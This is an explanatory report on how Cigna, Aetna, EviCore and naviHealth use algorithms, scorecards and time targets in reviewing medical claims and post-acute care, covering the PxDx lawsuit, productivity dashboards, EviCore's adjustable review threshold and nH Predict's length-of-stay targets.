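The ruling also allows a patient to challenge the process without first proving that the denial was wrong. Drozd found it enough to allege that Cigna broke the plan's terms by leaving decisions about medical necessity to PxDx. The order does not discuss the clause about procedures varying by service, so Cigna may well raise it again.

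Cigna also argued that ERISA's requirement of a "full and fair review" applies only once a patient appeals a denial. The federal claims rule does place its requirement to consult a health professional at that stage. The judge did not need to resolve the argument because the patients' plans promised a medical director's decision. Members of a plan without such a promise would have a weaker case, and an insurer could presumably protect itself by removing the promise from its plan documents, unless a statute also required a clinician to decide.

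### California's clinician requirement

Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The state added provisions on AI to the same section in 2024, but the patients' claim rests on this older rule, which does not mention software. The patients sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits business practices that break other laws.

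Cigna again argued that its medical directors approve or deny the claims. Judge Drozd again found that, on the facts alleged, PxDx was making the decisions. He added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a claim allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

Here the time per claim is evidence of who is making the decision. Drozd did not set a minimum review time, and the statute does not contain one. An average of 1.2 seconds makes it easy to infer that the doctor is not exercising judgment. An average of 30 seconds or a minute would be a harder case, especially for a question as simple as whether two codes match, and the order gives little guidance on how short an average would support the same inference.

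The state-law claim also had to get past ERISA preemption, the rule that ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. The patients argued that Cigna's duties under California law existed independently of any plan. Drozd said this argument addressed a different type of preemption, which Cigna was not asserting. He agreed that, under the type Cigna did assert, ERISA would normally override a state claim about the improper processing of benefits.

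The claim survived because ERISA has an exception for state laws that regulate insurance. To qualify, a law has to be aimed at insurers and substantially affect how they and their customers share risk. Drozd held that section 1367.01(e) does both. It applies to health plans and the companies they hire, and it prevents Californians from buying a cheaper policy that lets someone other than a clinician decide medical necessity. The judge also reasoned that requiring a clinician probably leads insurers to pay more claims, citing the allegation that PxDx saved money by denying claims that Cigna used to pay.

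This part of the ruling could matter in other states with similar laws, though a decision by one trial judge does not bind other courts. It may not help workers in self-insured plans, because state insurance law mostly does not apply to those plans. The order refers to the patients' plans as insured and does not examine how each one is funded.

### The case after the ruling

The patients had 21 days to file a new complaint and chose not to, so their claim for benefits remains dismissed. The case is now about how Cigna decided claims. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that its benefit decisions had violated ERISA and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

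The two sides then set out their positions in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed on May 23. Cigna had not disputed the 1.2-second average in its earlier public responses to ProPublica, but its lawyers disputed it in the report, without offering another figure. They said the evidence would show that the allegation was inaccurate, and that it would not support the patients' claims in any case.

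They did describe more fully what the doctors look at: the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". A medical director who agreed that the service was unnecessary could then approve the denial. The list does not include medical records, which fits what former employees told ProPublica. If the evidence supports Cigna's description, the dispute may depend on whether a quick look at the codes and the policy counts as a medical director's determination. The time spent would still matter, because a doctor can do little with even this short list in a second or so.

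Cigna also said that Drozd had dismissed the benefits claim after finding nothing in the plans that required coverage "or prohibits the use of a system like PxDx". That is a fair summary of the ruling on coverage, but the statement about PxDx does not appear in that part of the order. It is also hard to reconcile with Drozd's conclusion that using PxDx as alleged violated the plans' medical-director provision.

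The next question is whether the case can proceed as a class action. The patients say it can, because Cigna used the same process on everyone. They propose a nationwide class of ERISA plan members and a California class. Cigna objects that the reasons for denial vary by service and claim, since each procedure has its own coverage policy. It adds that only some members appealed. It also says that some members saw in-network doctors, who should not have billed them for the unpaid amount, while others went out of network and may or may not have paid a bill.

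Dropping the benefits claim probably helps the patients, because a court can decide whether a medical director made the decisions without deciding whether thousands of people needed their tests. Cigna's objections are stronger on money, since someone who never received a bill has lost much less than someone who paid one.

### Snyder and the path to trial

A second proposed class action, *Snyder v. Cigna*, has been before a federal court in Connecticut since November 2, 2023, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The plaintiffs make similar allegations about PxDx and also accuse Cigna of violating ERISA and state unfair-competition law. Law360 reported in March 2024 that Cigna had asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it a misunderstanding based on a "misleading" news article. It is unclear whether or how the judge ruled. The exchange of evidence began the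 same month, so its start does not show that the judge denied the request.

Another Connecticut resident, Paige Van Pelt, brought a nearly identical suit, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. By May 2025, the parties in California listed *Snyder* as the only related case still active.

The California and Connecticut cases now share much of their evidence. The lawyers agreed to search the same Cigna employees' files with the same search terms, and later to question each Cigna witness only once for both cases. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, they reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages. Lawyers first deposed a witness speaking for the company on April 21, 2026, and had questioned seven more Cigna witnesses by the time of the filing. These records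 and testimony should be much better evidence of how doctors used PxDx than the complaint or Cigna's summaries, but most are not public.

The number of named plaintiffs in California has fallen to two, Dababneh and Rentsch. Abbas left the case under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), filed on August 12. The parties gave no reason. Only Dababneh still has a state-law claim, over a vitamin D test she had in September 2022, so the proposed California class depends on her, at least for now.

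In the August 24 filing, the parties asked Drozd for about two more weeks so they could question Cigna's remaining company representative on October 13–15. They proposed the following schedule.

| Step | Proposed date |
|---|---|
| Patients ask the court to certify the classes | October 29, 2026 |
| Cigna responds | January 11, 2027 |
| Patients reply | March 15, 2027 |
| Experts finish giving evidence | April 14, 2027 |
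| Last day for most other motions | May 17, 2027 |

Neither Drozd's approval of these dates nor the patients' filing of their request on October 29 has been confirmed. The filing lists November 30, 2027, as the trial date under the court's existing schedule, and the parties did not ask to move it. The August 12 stipulation lists the trial date as "Not Set", but the later filing is probably more reliable because it cites a specific scheduling order. The trial could still be delayed, since Cigna's response on class certification would not be due until January 2027 and both sides expect to ask for a ruling without a trial after the judge decides on certification.

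## Time targets, scorecards and savings contracts

PxDx dealt with cheap tests that patients had already had. Cigna's medical directors also decide, before treatment, whether the company will pay for surgery and expensive drugs. They can read the patient's medical records for these decisions, but three former directors say Cigna valued speed, and one says she nearly lost her job for reading carefully. The former directors say the pressure came from a monthly scorecard, and they don't describe an order to deny care.

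### Debby Day and the "productivity dashboard"

Debby Day was a medical director at Cigna from November 2005 until she retired in late spring 2022. She reviewed the requests that a nurse wanted to deny or was unsure about. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, reported that her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk being fired.

Day did not object to denials as such. Early in the job, she noticed that some doctors were giving patients intravenous immunoglobulin (IVIG) when it made no medical sense. IVIG is a costly infusion that helps people with weak immune systems fight infection. She wrote Cigna's first policy on when to cover it. By her account, the policy saved millions of dollars, and Cigna rewarded her with bonuses and stock options.

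Cigna later moved much of the nurses' work to the Philippines, and Day says the files she received had more and more mistakes. She recalls that one nurse recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, but the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. She also recalls that another nurse entered a mother's name as the patient when the request was for her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. A doctor who trusted the nurse's summary would probably have missed both errors. There is no count of how often such errors occurred.

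According to Day and another former medical director, some colleagues simply pasted in the denial wording the nurse had prepared. People at Cigna called this "click and close". Cigna said it was unaware of the term, would not tolerate the practice, and does not allow its doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation.

Each month, Cigna sent more than 70 medical directors a spreadsheet that let them compare their output with their colleagues'. One of Day's managers called it the "productivity dashboard" in a written evaluation. Rucker and Armstrong examined the versions for January and February 2022, which listed a handle time for each type of task. The time was four minutes for a prior authorization, four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, and two to five for most drug requests.

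Cigna said the handle time was the average time its medical directors took to issue a decision. Day and others understood it as the most time they should spend. It may have been both, since an employer can measure an average and then hold people to it. In a 2019 email, Day's boss mentioned "the allotment allowed for certain cases", which sounds more like a limit than an average.

The dashboard also gave each doctor a percentage score. Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, so the reporters looked for a formula that fit:

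Score = (number of cases of each type × handle time for that type, added together) ÷ hours worked

This formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the rest. Cigna said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate and that the formula might be too, but did not say what was wrong with either.

Cigna also denied that the figure measured speed, saying it compared the time a doctor spent on medical decisions with the time spent on other work, such as meetings and training. That would be a fair description if every doctor took exactly the standard time, but the reporters' formula uses the standard time however long the doctor actually took. A doctor who spends an eight-hour day carefully deciding 60 prior authorizations scores 50%, as does one who decides the same 60 in four hours and spends the other four in meetings.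 Some Cigna doctors scored above 100%, which is impossible for a share of working time but can happen when doctors work faster than the standard time.

In October 2020, Cigna put Day on a performance improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median for medical directors. If she failed, Cigna could fire her. Day appealed to human resources, where an employee replied that her supervisor appreciated her attention to detail but had metrics "that he must hold everyone to". In a call Day recorded, the supervisor told her that "nobody's asking you not to do quality work" but that they needed to raise her productivity soon. Day refused to change how she worked, and Cigna never fired her. In January 2022, a third of her colleagues scored lower than she did, and in February a quarter did.

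Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" whose views did not represent those of its other doctors. It said the improvement plan was meant to help her meet "the most basic standards to support patient care" and that an internal inquiry into her complaint had found no wrongdoing. It first told the reporters that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, not to evaluate doctors. Later it said managers might use the metric as "one data point" when a doctor was a significant outlier, which fits better with Day's improvement plan.

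Cigna says medical directors' pay does not depend on denials or on their handle time. But Day's boss wrote in the 2019 email that "transaction volume" was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna's statement could still be literally true, because such a bonus would reward volume rather than denials. For the same reason, the federal ban on rewarding reviewers for supporting denials may not cover it. Other targets are closer to the outcome of a review, such as those naviHealth allegedly set for the length of nursing home stays.

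Day kept asking how Cigna measured quality. She said that she and others asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, but nobody would tell them. A scorecard that included each doctor's overturn rate would at least have given hasty reviewers a reason to slow down. The pharmacy chain Walgreens went further in 2022 and dropped speed from its pharmacists' performance reviews, after some people alleged that it could lead to dangerous mistakes.

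According to HealthLeaders, Timothy Hauser, a deputy assistant secretary at the US Department of Labor, has since told ProPublica that the department was investigating how insurers oversee doctors who repeatedly deny mental health coverage, including whether those doctors review cases in a "fair and dispassionate" way.

### What a doctor can read in four minutes

Suppose a doctor who reads 250 words a minute has four minutes to review a request, which comes with ten pages of medical records at 400 words a page. Reading the nurse's summary takes one minute, checking the coverage policy takes two, and recording an approval takes half a minute. The remaining half minute is enough to read 125 words of the records, or about a third of a page. Reading all ten pages would take 16 minutes, and skimming them three times as fast would still take more than five.

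The next table compares four ways of handling the request, using the same illustrative figures. It assumes that writing an original denial takes three minutes and pasting in the nurse's wording takes half a minute.

| What the doctor does | Summary | Records | Policy | Decision | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves without reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pastes in the nurse's denial | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
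| Approves after a full review | 1 | 16 | 2 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| Denies after a full review | 1 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 22 |

Cigna and one of its former medical directors disagree about whether approving or denying a claim is quicker. Cigna said that approving every claim would be "far quicker", because a denial requires a deeper look at the clinical data, a letter, and possibly a second review by a senior doctor and a call to the treating doctor. The former director, who spoke to Rucker and Armstrong anonymously, said that denying was far quicker because the nurse had already supplied the wording.

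Both could be right. In the table, a careful denial takes longer than a careful approval, and approving everything unread is fastest. But pasting in the nurse's denial takes less than a tenth of the time it takes to discover that the nurse was wrong. A rushed doctor has to choose between approving unread and pasting in the denial, and a hasty decision is probably easier to defend when it agrees with the nurse. Nurses had already approved the straightforward requests, so agreeing with them on the rest would often have meant denying.

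Day's 70% target allowed slightly more time per case than the handle time. If prior authorizations filled the whole month, a score of 70% would allow an average of 5.7 minutes for each. A doctor who spent 20 minutes on every case would score 20%. To reach 70%, a doctor could give a full 20-minute review to about 23% of the cases and paste in the nurse's denial for the other 77%. Any time in meetings would reduce the share of cases that could get a full review.

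Many real cases don't require ten pages of reading. A request may depend on a single lab result. A doctor can still spend half an hour on one difficult file under the target, but has to make up the time on other patients' files.

### Jay Ken Iinuma and the nurses' summaries

Jay Ken Iinuma, Aetna's medical director for Southern California from March 2012 to February 2015, testified that he left reviewing the records to nurses. He was testifying in a lawsuit by Gillen Washington, who has a rare immune disorder. When Washington was 19, Aetna refused to pay for an infusion of IVIG, the same treatment that Day's policy restricted at Cigna. Washington sued in 2015 and alleged that the refusal almost killed him. Aetna responded that he had not provided blood work it requested, and that it resumed coverage once he had the tests.

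CNN's *Aetna settles lawsuit at heart of California investigation* (2019) quotes from the October 2016 deposition. Washington's lawyer, Scott Glovsky, asked Iinuma whether he ever looked at medical records, and Iinuma replied, "No, I did not." He said nurses went through the records and gave him the information he needed, such as lab values. He worked this way throughout his time at Aetna and recalled that the company had trained him to do so. He also said he knew almost nothing about Washington's condition.

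CNN first reported the testimony in February 2018. Aetna responded that the comments were "taken out of context" and that medical records were "an integral part of the clinical review process", according to AJMC, a managed-care journal. In a statement published by PropertyCasualty360 (2018), the company complained that Washington's lawyers had promoted the story days before the trial was due to start.

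Aetna also released a new sworn statement from Iinuma, taken without Glovsky present. In it, Iinuma said he had understood "medical record" to mean a patient's entire file, with every chart, note and test result, and that he had looked at the relevant portions. That is possible, because patients and doctors rarely send an insurer the whole file, but it fits poorly with the transcript. There, Iinuma volunteered a correction on this point and explained that he did not have to review the records because the nurse did. In November 2016 he had signed a correction sheet, under penalty of perjury, that left those answers unchanged.

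In this account, a nurse turned the file into a recommendation and the doctor acted on it, with no mention of an algorithm. That is better than PxDx in one respect, because someone with clinical training had read the individual patient's records. Relying on colleagues' summaries is also an ordinary part of medical work. Day caught the confusion between the neck and the hip because she checked, but a doctor who sees only what the nurse passes on cannot easily tell what the nurse has missed.

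Heavy caseloads give doctors good reason to rely on summaries. ProPublica cites court testimony from a case involving Aetna that one medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year. Over 2,000 working hours, that is 12 minutes per case. This is three times Cigna's handle time for a prior authorization, but still not long for a complicated patient.

California's insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, opened an investigation into Aetna. He said in the California Department of Insurance's *Insurance Commissioner Dave Jones issues statement confirming Aetna investigation* (2018) that denying coverage without a physician ever reviewing the records "could be a violation of the law". KFF Health News' *California's Regulators To Investigate Aetna's Medical Coverage Decisions* reported that the investigation would cover denials from Iinuma's time at the company. The department regulated only a small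 fraction of California's health plans, though these included several Aetna policies. Colorado, Washington and Connecticut also opened inquiries.

Aetna settled with Washington in late March 2019, before the trial, so no jury heard how Aetna's medical directors made decisions. Neither side disclosed the terms, and a spokesperson for Aetna's parent company said settlements are "by no means an admission of wrongdoing". California's investigation was still open a month later, under a new commissioner, and the department does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

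A different state agency, the California Department of Managed Health Care, did act against Aetna over emergency room claims. In 2019 it concluded that Aetna had wrongly denied 93% of the claims in a sample. Aetna had applied the wrong standard for emergency care, a mistake a doctor could make just as easily after reading the whole file.

### EviCore's "dial"

Insurers can also hire another company to review requests. EviCore, which Cigna has owned since 2018, is the largest of these companies. It works with more than 100 insurers, whose plans cover about 100 million people, and specializes in reviewing requests for expensive care such as scans, cancer treatment and heart procedures. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated it in October 2024, using internal documents, company data and interviews with dozens of people, most of whom spoke anonymously.

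When a doctor's office enters a request, EviCore's algorithm either approves it or passes it to the company's nurses and doctors. Only a doctor can issue the final denial. Former employees say EviCore could still use this arrangement to increase denials, even though it appears to provide the safeguard that critics of automated denials ask for.

They said the algorithm estimates the chance that a request will be approved, and EviCore decides how high that chance must be for the request to skip human review. Some insiders called this adjustable threshold "the dial". A request that scores 80% is approved automatically if the threshold is 75%, but if the threshold is 95%, it goes to a reviewer, who may deny it. Five former employees said EviCore could adjust the algorithm to send more requests to review.

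Suppose 1,000 requests arrive. The algorithm scores 600 of them at 95% or higher, 250 between 75% and 95%, and 150 below 75%. Reviewers refuse 12% of the middle group and 40% of the lowest group. The doctors have ten hours in total for the requests that reach them.

| | Threshold at 75% | Threshold at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approvals | 850 | 600 |
| Requests for human review | 150 | 400 |
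| Denials | 60 | 90 |
| Doctor's time per request | 4 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

Raising the threshold increases denials by half, even though each reviewer applies the same guidelines in the same way, because only a person can deny a request. Unless the company adds staff, reviewers also have less time for each request, which could make them more likely to accept whatever recommendation they are given.

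The extra 30 denials in the example might all be correct, in which case the lower threshold would have led to 30 approvals for care the patients didn't need. A company that sets the threshold to send more requests to human review could be acting cautiously. But the reason former employees gave for moving the threshold is troubling. Several said that EviCore adjusted the algorithm, without telling its clients, when it was not saving insurers enough money to prove its worth. When doctors or employers complained about too many denials, an insurer could ask EviCore to approve more requests, and it would.

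A former employee said Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which send more cases to clinical review. Aetna did not directly answer a question about this but said it never automates medical necessity denials. Cigna did not respond to questions about its use of such plans.

EviCore's reviewers also worked to a quota, according to Gail Miller, an obstetric specialist who worked there for nine months from 2018. Miller said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, and that many requests came from outside her specialty. That pace works out to one decision every four minutes, the same as Cigna's handle time for a prior authorization.

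In a statement on EviCore's behalf, Cigna said that EviCore uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care and reduce the administrative burden on providers". EviCore said that it bases decisions solely on its medical guidelines, updates them regularly and interprets them the same way for every client. It added that the most common reason for a denial is that the doctor left out necessary information. One former employee disputed that clients were treated equally and recalled executives asking reviewers to watch the guidelines more closely for a particular client because "we're not showing savings".

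An algorithm that only approves requests still affects the number of denials through the requests it does not approve, so EviCore's statement does not rule out the dial even if it is accurate. Jones, who was no longer commissioner by then, told ProPublica that changing the amount of manual review did not appear to violate any standard. He was more concerned about how EviCore is paid.

### Contracts that reward lower spending

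Some insurers pay EviCore a flat fee. Others sign what the industry calls risk contracts, which make EviCore responsible for paying the claims. If an insurer has been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore brings the cost down to $9 million, EviCore keeps the $1 million difference or splits it with the insurer. A former executive said profit margins on these contracts were "exponentially higher".

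Under such a contract, refusing a $1,000 scan is worth up to $1,000 to EviCore. A four-minute review by a doctor paid $150 an hour costs $10. Sending a doubtful request to a reviewer can therefore break even at a 1% chance of a lasting denial, not counting the cost of nurses, letters and appeals. On a flat fee, EviCore gains nothing directly from a denial, but it still has to persuade the insurer to renew. It advertises a 3-to-1 return, meaning an insurer spends $3 less on care and other costs for every $1 it pays EviCore.

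EviCore says its reviewers work separately from the teams that build its algorithms and negotiate with clients. This separation should protect reviewers from being told to save money on a particular contract, but it doesn't stop someone on the business side from changing how many cases reviewers receive. Jones said pay based on reducing claims "suggests that the claim settlement procedure is not objective". Medicare's pilot program for prior authorization has raised similar questions about how the government pays its vendors.

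ProPublica calculated from company data that EviCore had fully or partly refused almost 20% of requests in Arkansas since 2021, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. EviCore handles the kinds of care that insurers question most, so its higher rate does not prove that its contracts caused the difference.

Denial rates also miss requests that doctors never make. A 2019 presentation to Vermont's Medicaid program, an EviCore client, showed that requests had fallen by 38% for heart scans and 16% for radiology scans in a little over a year. EviCore calls this the "sentinel effect" and says doctors order less inappropriate care once they know the latest evidence. Doctors say the process wears them down and they give up on legitimate requests too. The drop in requests fits both explanations. Vermont said EviCore had helped it make sound decisions, but it later stopped requiring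 prior authorization for these scans and ended the contract.

Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old former welder in Ohio, had become short of breath. In late 2021, his doctor asked UnitedHealthcare to cover a heart catheterization, an examination of the arteries through a thin tube. EviCore, acting for the insurer, refused the request twice and then approved a cheaper stress test. Cupp had the test in March 2022 and died of cardiac arrest the following night.

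ProPublica consulted four heart experts. Three thought the catheterization was appropriate, and one would have started with the stress test. One of the four said the procedure might have saved Cupp's life. EviCore and UnitedHealthcare declined to discuss the case, and it is not known how long the reviewers spent on it. More time might not have helped if EviCore's guidelines favored the stress test, but the experts' disagreement suggests that the case needed more than four minutes of review.

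Reviewers also need the relevant documents. In a lawsuit against Carelon, EviCore's largest competitor, plaintiffs alleged that the company had set its fax machines to accept only five to ten pages and then denied longer requests for lack of documentation. Carelon denied the allegations and settled for $13 million in 2022 without admitting fault.

### The case for fast review

Some of the care that doctors request is unnecessary, and some is harmful. Insurers cite studies estimating that 20% to 45% of some treatments is wasteful or ineffective. Day, who is otherwise a critic of the system, encountered an example with IVIG. If insurers checked nothing, patients would have more unneeded procedures, and everyone would pay for them through premiums.

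The speed of a review matters as well as its thoroughness. Cigna told Rucker and Armstrong that prior authorization requests are often urgent, and a thorough review that arrives too late does not help a patient waiting for cancer drugs. A department that spends 20 minutes on each request instead of four needs five times as many doctors to keep up. If it cannot hire them, everyone waits longer, including patients whose requests are easy to approve.

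Longer reviews also cost more, but how much this matters depends on the care. At $150 an hour, 20 minutes of a doctor's time costs $50 and four minutes costs $10. The extra $40 is about 13% of the typical $315 price of Cupp's stress test, but about 1% of the $3,500 price of a catheterization. It may be better not to require review of cheap tests at all, and the cost of the doctor's time is a weak reason to rush the review of an expensive or urgent procedure.

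The argument for speed is strongest for approvals, which don't need a doctor. According to The Cigna Group's *Transparency Report 2025*, the company approved and paid about 95% of roughly 155 million medical claims when they first arrived. It also dropped prior authorization for 345 tests, procedures and services, which it estimates cut medical requests by about 15%, or 521,000 a year.

Cigna also says that it approved 80% of medical prior authorizations within a day, and 53% of those submitted electronically within minutes, using rules without manual review. According to the endnotes, these are percentages of the requests it approved, so they don't show how long Cigna took to deny a request or how long a doctor spent on it. In the same publication, Cigna says that less than 6% of customers went through prior authorization in 2025 and less than 2% had a denial. If the true figures are close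 to those limits, about a third of the customers who needed approval received at least one initial refusal.

On September 30, 2026, Cigna announced a multiyear, $3 billion productivity program that will use AI. *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) lists the program's aims as automating and modernizing processes, managing suppliers better and making employees more efficient. The first aim includes digitizing "front- and back-office activities", which could cover claims review but is not a plan to automate medical directors' decisions.

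In April 2026 Cigna began looking for a partner or another option for EviCore, its prior authorization subsidiary. Its incoming chief executive, Brian Evanko, cited the industry's progress on "standardizing and automating prior authorization services", according to Becker's *Cigna weighs 'strategic alternatives' for prior auth, utilization management subsidiary*. Aetna is also automating, and credits an AI claims adviser with cutting its claims processing time by more than 20%.

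If software takes over the easy approvals, the requests that reach doctors will be harder on average. A handle time calculated from the old mix of cases would then be too short, and a doctor working as carefully as before would look slower. Cigna told Rucker and Armstrong in 2024 that it was "reassessing" its use of the dashboard because of the "inadvertent confusion" it had caused. It is unclear what the company decided.

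## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and care after hospital

naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, manages post-acute care (nursing, rehabilitation or home care after a hospital stay) for Medicare Advantage plans run by UnitedHealthcare, Humana and several regional insurers. Cigna used scorecards to track how fast its medical directors worked, whereas naviHealth gave its staff the target of matching patients' stays in nursing facilities to the length nH Predict had predicted.

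In *Finalist*, a collection of four stories for the health news outlet STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) investigated how naviHealth used the tool. They relied on internal documents and on current and former employees, most of them anonymous.

NaviHealth began with the algorithm. Tom Scully, who had run Medicare under President George W. Bush, bought a small data firm called SeniorMetrix for $6 million and renamed it naviHealth. It offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital and to share the savings with their insurers. The company had two other owners before UnitedHealth bought it in May 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion.

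### How the tool arrives at a discharge date

A case manager, whom the company calls a care coordinator, enters the patient's main diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, then answers questions about what the patient can do. For one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, the questions included how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to get to the toilet. Within minutes, the software estimated that he would stay 17 days.

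nH Predict makes this estimate by finding similar people in a database of 6 million past patients. It produces a six-page report on the patient's mobility and mental abilities, the therapy they will need, their expected length of stay and a target discharge date. Two more outputs appear in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a filing in the *Lokken* lawsuit over the tool. They are the risk that the patient will return to the hospital and the places where similar patients went next.

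According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth ran the tool while the patient was still in the hospital and again on arrival at the nursing facility. Under a training document, case managers were to discuss the predicted date with the patient and the facility's staff on the first visit, so that a denial would not surprise anyone, and again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. As the date approached, the case manager collected the patient's records and either approved more days or sent the case to a medical director, the only person who could end coverage.

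Medical directors sometimes saw the prediction too. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth medical director cited that number in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and two days later her insurer, Security Health Plan, issued its denial. Her coverage stopped on the 17th day, and a judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". This is good evidence that one doctor treated the prediction as a reason to stop paying, but the case involved another insurer's plan and happened before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth.

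An estimate based on similar patients is roughly an average, so many people will need longer. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, told STAT that the neediest patients would suffer if an insurer applied the average to everyone. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that length of stay is not "some biological variable". Some people leave a nursing home because they can no longer pay, and the data includes their short stays. If the data also includes stays that naviHealth cut short, its predictions could get shorter even though patients aren't recovering any faster.

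naviHealth said it had built the database over many years from providers' reports, but declined to give details. In 2023 it could not point to any peer-reviewed study of how accurate the predicted dates were. The *Lokken* plaintiffs allege a 90% error rate.

### Dolores Millam's broken leg

Dolores Millam fell and broke her leg in the summer of 2020. She had surgery and entered a Wisconsin nursing home on August 3, covered by a UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan. She also had heart disease, diabetes and chronic pain. Her doctor had ordered her to stay off the leg for at least six weeks, but the insurer's algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days.

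A couple of days after that date, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, Millam received notice that payment for her care had ended. She still could not put weight on her left leg, and staff moved her with a Hoyer lift, a large harness for people who can't use their legs. She needed round-the-clock help with dressing, eating and other basic tasks. After the denial, a speech therapist wrote that memory problems made it unsafe for her to live independently.

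Her daughter, Holly Hennessy, kept her in the nursing home and appealed. They lost the first two appeals. Livanta, a contractor that reviews such cases for Medicare, found that Millam had no medical issues requiring daily skilled nursing care. Hennessy then got help from a Wisconsin agency that assists older people and took the case to a judge.

Millam went home in late October owing almost $40,000. The judge held a video hearing a few days later and ruled on November 25 that the insurer had given no good reason to deny care to a patient who was still "a safety risk", and that it should cover her treatment in full.

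The notice came so soon after the predicted date that the prediction probably affected its timing. That alone doesn't show that a doctor relied on the prediction, because UnitedHealth says the tool helps schedule reviews. Livanta, an outside reviewer, also thought that coverage could end, which complicates the case further. UnitedHealthcare declined to discuss Millam's care, citing privacy law.

### The 1% target

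Former employees told Ross and Herman that they had less freedom to depart from the algorithm after UnitedHealth took over. In 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay no more than 101 days in total.

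Suppose a case manager has 50 patients a month, or 600 a year, each with a predicted stay of 17 days. Suppose also that the predictions are right on average, but actual stays have a standard deviation of eight days. The table shows how often this case manager would miss each target by chance, even if every patient left on exactly the right day.

| | 3% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Extra days allowed per month, for all 50 patients | 25.5 | 8.5 |
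| Chance of missing the target in a given month | 33% | 44% |
| Chance of missing the target over a year | 6% | 30% |

One complicated patient could use up the whole month's allowance. LeadingAge, a group that represents nursing homes, told the Senate about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days who had a prescription for another 16 days of intravenous medicine. Covering those extra days would take nearly twice the 8.5 days in the example.

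A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. If a case manager missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons. But STAT found the target in a document listing one case manager's annual goals. A 1% target is very strict for one person's patients, though it makes some statistical sense company-wide, because chance variation mostly cancels out over 100,000 patients.

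The 2023 target also included "short stays", in which patients soon return to the hospital or choose to recover at home. If these counted in full, a patient who went back to the hospital on day 3 of a predicted 17 would give the case manager 14 spare days, so a bad outcome for the patient would make the target easier to meet.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager in Georgia, said naviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023 for missing her goals. The company had first put her on a performance plan. Her goals included the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines, and she said she missed the deadlines because she had too many patients. Her firing is therefore not a clear example of punishment for disagreeing with the algorithm, though she said that meeting the targets would have meant disregarding what patients needed.

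Other former employees described milder consequences, saying that managers questioned staff who asked for longer stays and suggested retraining for those who did so repeatedly. One training document included a reply for case managers to give nurses who said a patient was unsafe to leave. Case managers were to explain that the prediction drew on similar patients around the country. The document followed this with the question, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes, not to set an absolute rule.

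Appeals counted against case managers as well. Lynch said a supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often. Another former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so the company could start another review. She said a new denial followed "99.9%" of the time, presumably a figure of speech.

Gloria Bent said she won two appeals over her husband Gary's nursing home stay in July 2022. A third denial came a few days after the second win, and she lost that appeal. Gary went home with a fever and was in the hospital the next day with what proved to be bacterial meningitis.

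naviHealth said that it sometimes issued repeated denials because an obstacle to going home had gone away, for instance when a family had installed a wheelchair ramp. In other cases, it said, it simply disagreed with Medicare's contractor.

### Pressure before the doctor signs

According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors signed PxDx denials in batches without seeing medical records, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. naviHealth's process includes much more human work. A nurse or therapist speaks with the patient and assembles the records, and a doctor then decides on that one patient. STAT did not report how long these doctors spend on each case, and nobody has reported a time close to Cigna's. Investigators who looked only at the doctor's time and access to the file might conclude that the review was real.

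STAT describes pressure earlier in the process, on case managers, to agree with a prediction. A case manager can approve more days without a doctor but cannot deny them, so the length-of-stay target discouraged the only decision that case managers could make alone. When they held back from extending a stay, the medical director received a file from a colleague who had a reason not to argue for the patient.

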